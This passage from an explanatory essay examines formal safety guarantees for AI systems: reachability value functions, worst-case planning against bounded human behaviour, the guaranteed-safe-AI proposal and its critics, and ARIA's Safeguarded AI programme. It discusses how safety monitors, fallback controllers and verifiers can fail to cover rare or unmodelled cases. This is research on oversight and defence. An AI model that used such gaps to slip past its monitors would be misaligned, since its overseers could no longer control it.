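Averaging also makes the size of the margin matter, whereas in the exact theory only the sign of the value determines whether a state is safe. If the value is m on success and −c on failure, the guardrail accepts an action whenever its probability of failure is below m/(m + c). This threshold is 1 in 11 for the payment. It is 5 in 6 for a car whose lowest margin is 0.5 metres if it clears an obstacle and −0.1 metres if it clips it. An engineer can reduce the accepted risk by giving failures a much larger negative margin, but can't reduce it to zero this way.

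Averaging over outcomes doesn't explain the crashes in the driving test, because the car's motion was deterministic. It would matter for an agent whose actions affect people, markets or other programs. But a worst-case equation might allow no actions there, because almost any action could conceivably end badly. Estimating the probability of failure directly, as SQRL did for the robot with the blocks, would at least show the 1% risk.

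A second simplification is the theory's assumption that each latent state corresponds to one true state. Suppose an agent wants to spend $150, and a web page shows a balance of $300 but doesn't show whether a $200 bill is about to arrive. If the agent assumes there is no bill, it calculates a margin of $150 after the purchase, but the account will be overdrawn by $50 if the bill arrives.

Pandya and colleagues note that when a latent state matches several true states, the safe set should exclude it if any of them is a failure, but they use a single estimate to keep the explanation simple. The trained network doesn't compute the worst case either. It learns from the simulator's true margins, so if bills are rare in training, its value for the page is again mostly an average over accounts without one.

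### Planning against a bounded set of human behaviors

*Human-AI Safety* proposes a more cautious treatment of one kind of uncertainty, the user's behavior. The designer specifies a set H(z) of actions that the person might take when the AI is in latent state z. The AI then plans against the worst of them:

V(z) = max over AI actions a of min over human actions h in H(z) of min{ l(z), average of V(z′) }

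This is the reachability game from control theory, with a person as the disturbance. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help with popcorn. If the chatbot suggests heating it in a bowl, the child may pick a metal one, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The chatbot only has to recognize that the child could pick a metal bowl, not estimate how likely that is.

The accompanying theorem holds for any nominal policy and any fallback policy, provided that the AI starts in a state the monitor classifies as safe, the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will succeed, and the person always acts within H(z). Under these conditions, the AI's latent state never enters the region that the AI itself would classify as a failure. A chatbot that cannot detect that it has hurt someone could therefore satisfy the theorem and still hurt people.

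The equation still averages over the AI's next observation. A rare observation could lead to failure even if the person stays within H(z), so a positive value alone does not meet the theorem's condition on the monitor. Meeting that condition would require taking the worst case over observations too.

The guarantee is useful only if H(z) describes how much advice changes what people do. If H(z) contains every possible action, an adviser like the one in the driving experiment can never help, because the worst-case driver ignores all advice. The safe set then contains only states from which every way of steering is safe. If H(z) contains only the recommended action, the guarantee does not cover the driver who rejects calm advice.

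For aircraft, engineers can base such bounds on the limits of thrust and angle of attack, but nobody has comparable limits for a conversation. *Human-AI Safety* suggests asking a language model to simulate many possible human responses. As with the sampled prompts in *GenCtrl*, this gives no worst-case bound even for the simulator. Using the responses to set a bound for real people also requires evidence that people behave like the simulator.

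People may also change their behavior in response to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A bound calibrated before that change could fail afterwards, as with the highway filter.

Some bounds are easier to justify because an engineer can enforce them. A payment card with a $100 limit restricts what a person or agent can spend, whatever the conversation was about. Harm from a misunderstanding or bad advice has no such limit. *Human-AI Safety* expects the field to be restricted to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future because learned models are approximate, which leaves room for very rare but catastrophic events.

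### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees for much wider settings than a driving track. They propose a world model that describes how an AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. These correspond to the dynamics, the failure set and the certificate in reachability analysis. They would again model people as a set of possible behaviors, all of which the verifier must check.

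The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is 37%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and someone has to show that the model's error rate in the real world is that low.

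Critics doubt that formal verification can guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved properties of the code, but not that the landing would succeed. For a chatbot, Dickson argues, a modeller wouldn't know which people to include, because a user could post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone. Writing the specification is just as difficult, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that verification only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world.

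Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is sound, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI needs only one dangerous plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way harm could happen.

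Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies with a more practical argument, that an imprecise model can still support a proof if it includes everything the real system might do. For example, a model that establishes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which fails at 60 will survive. Ammann would also monitor the system in operation and switch to a backup controller if observations contradict the model.

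Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates point only to such areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that anyone could build a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to yield useful proofs.

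Another commenter asked how a model could safely cover human psychology. One person suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate someone, and keeping the AI's output below that limit, but acknowledged that nobody knows the right number.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defended a narrower use of proofs in the same discussion. For a machine that makes DNA, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The proof wouldn't require a model of the human body, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

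The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped a planned machine-learning project because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon.

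Ammann now directs the programme. Its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that project to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme will put more weight on making society resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Later ones could include energy systems and medical devices, some with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much like a safety filter. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The plan predicts that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
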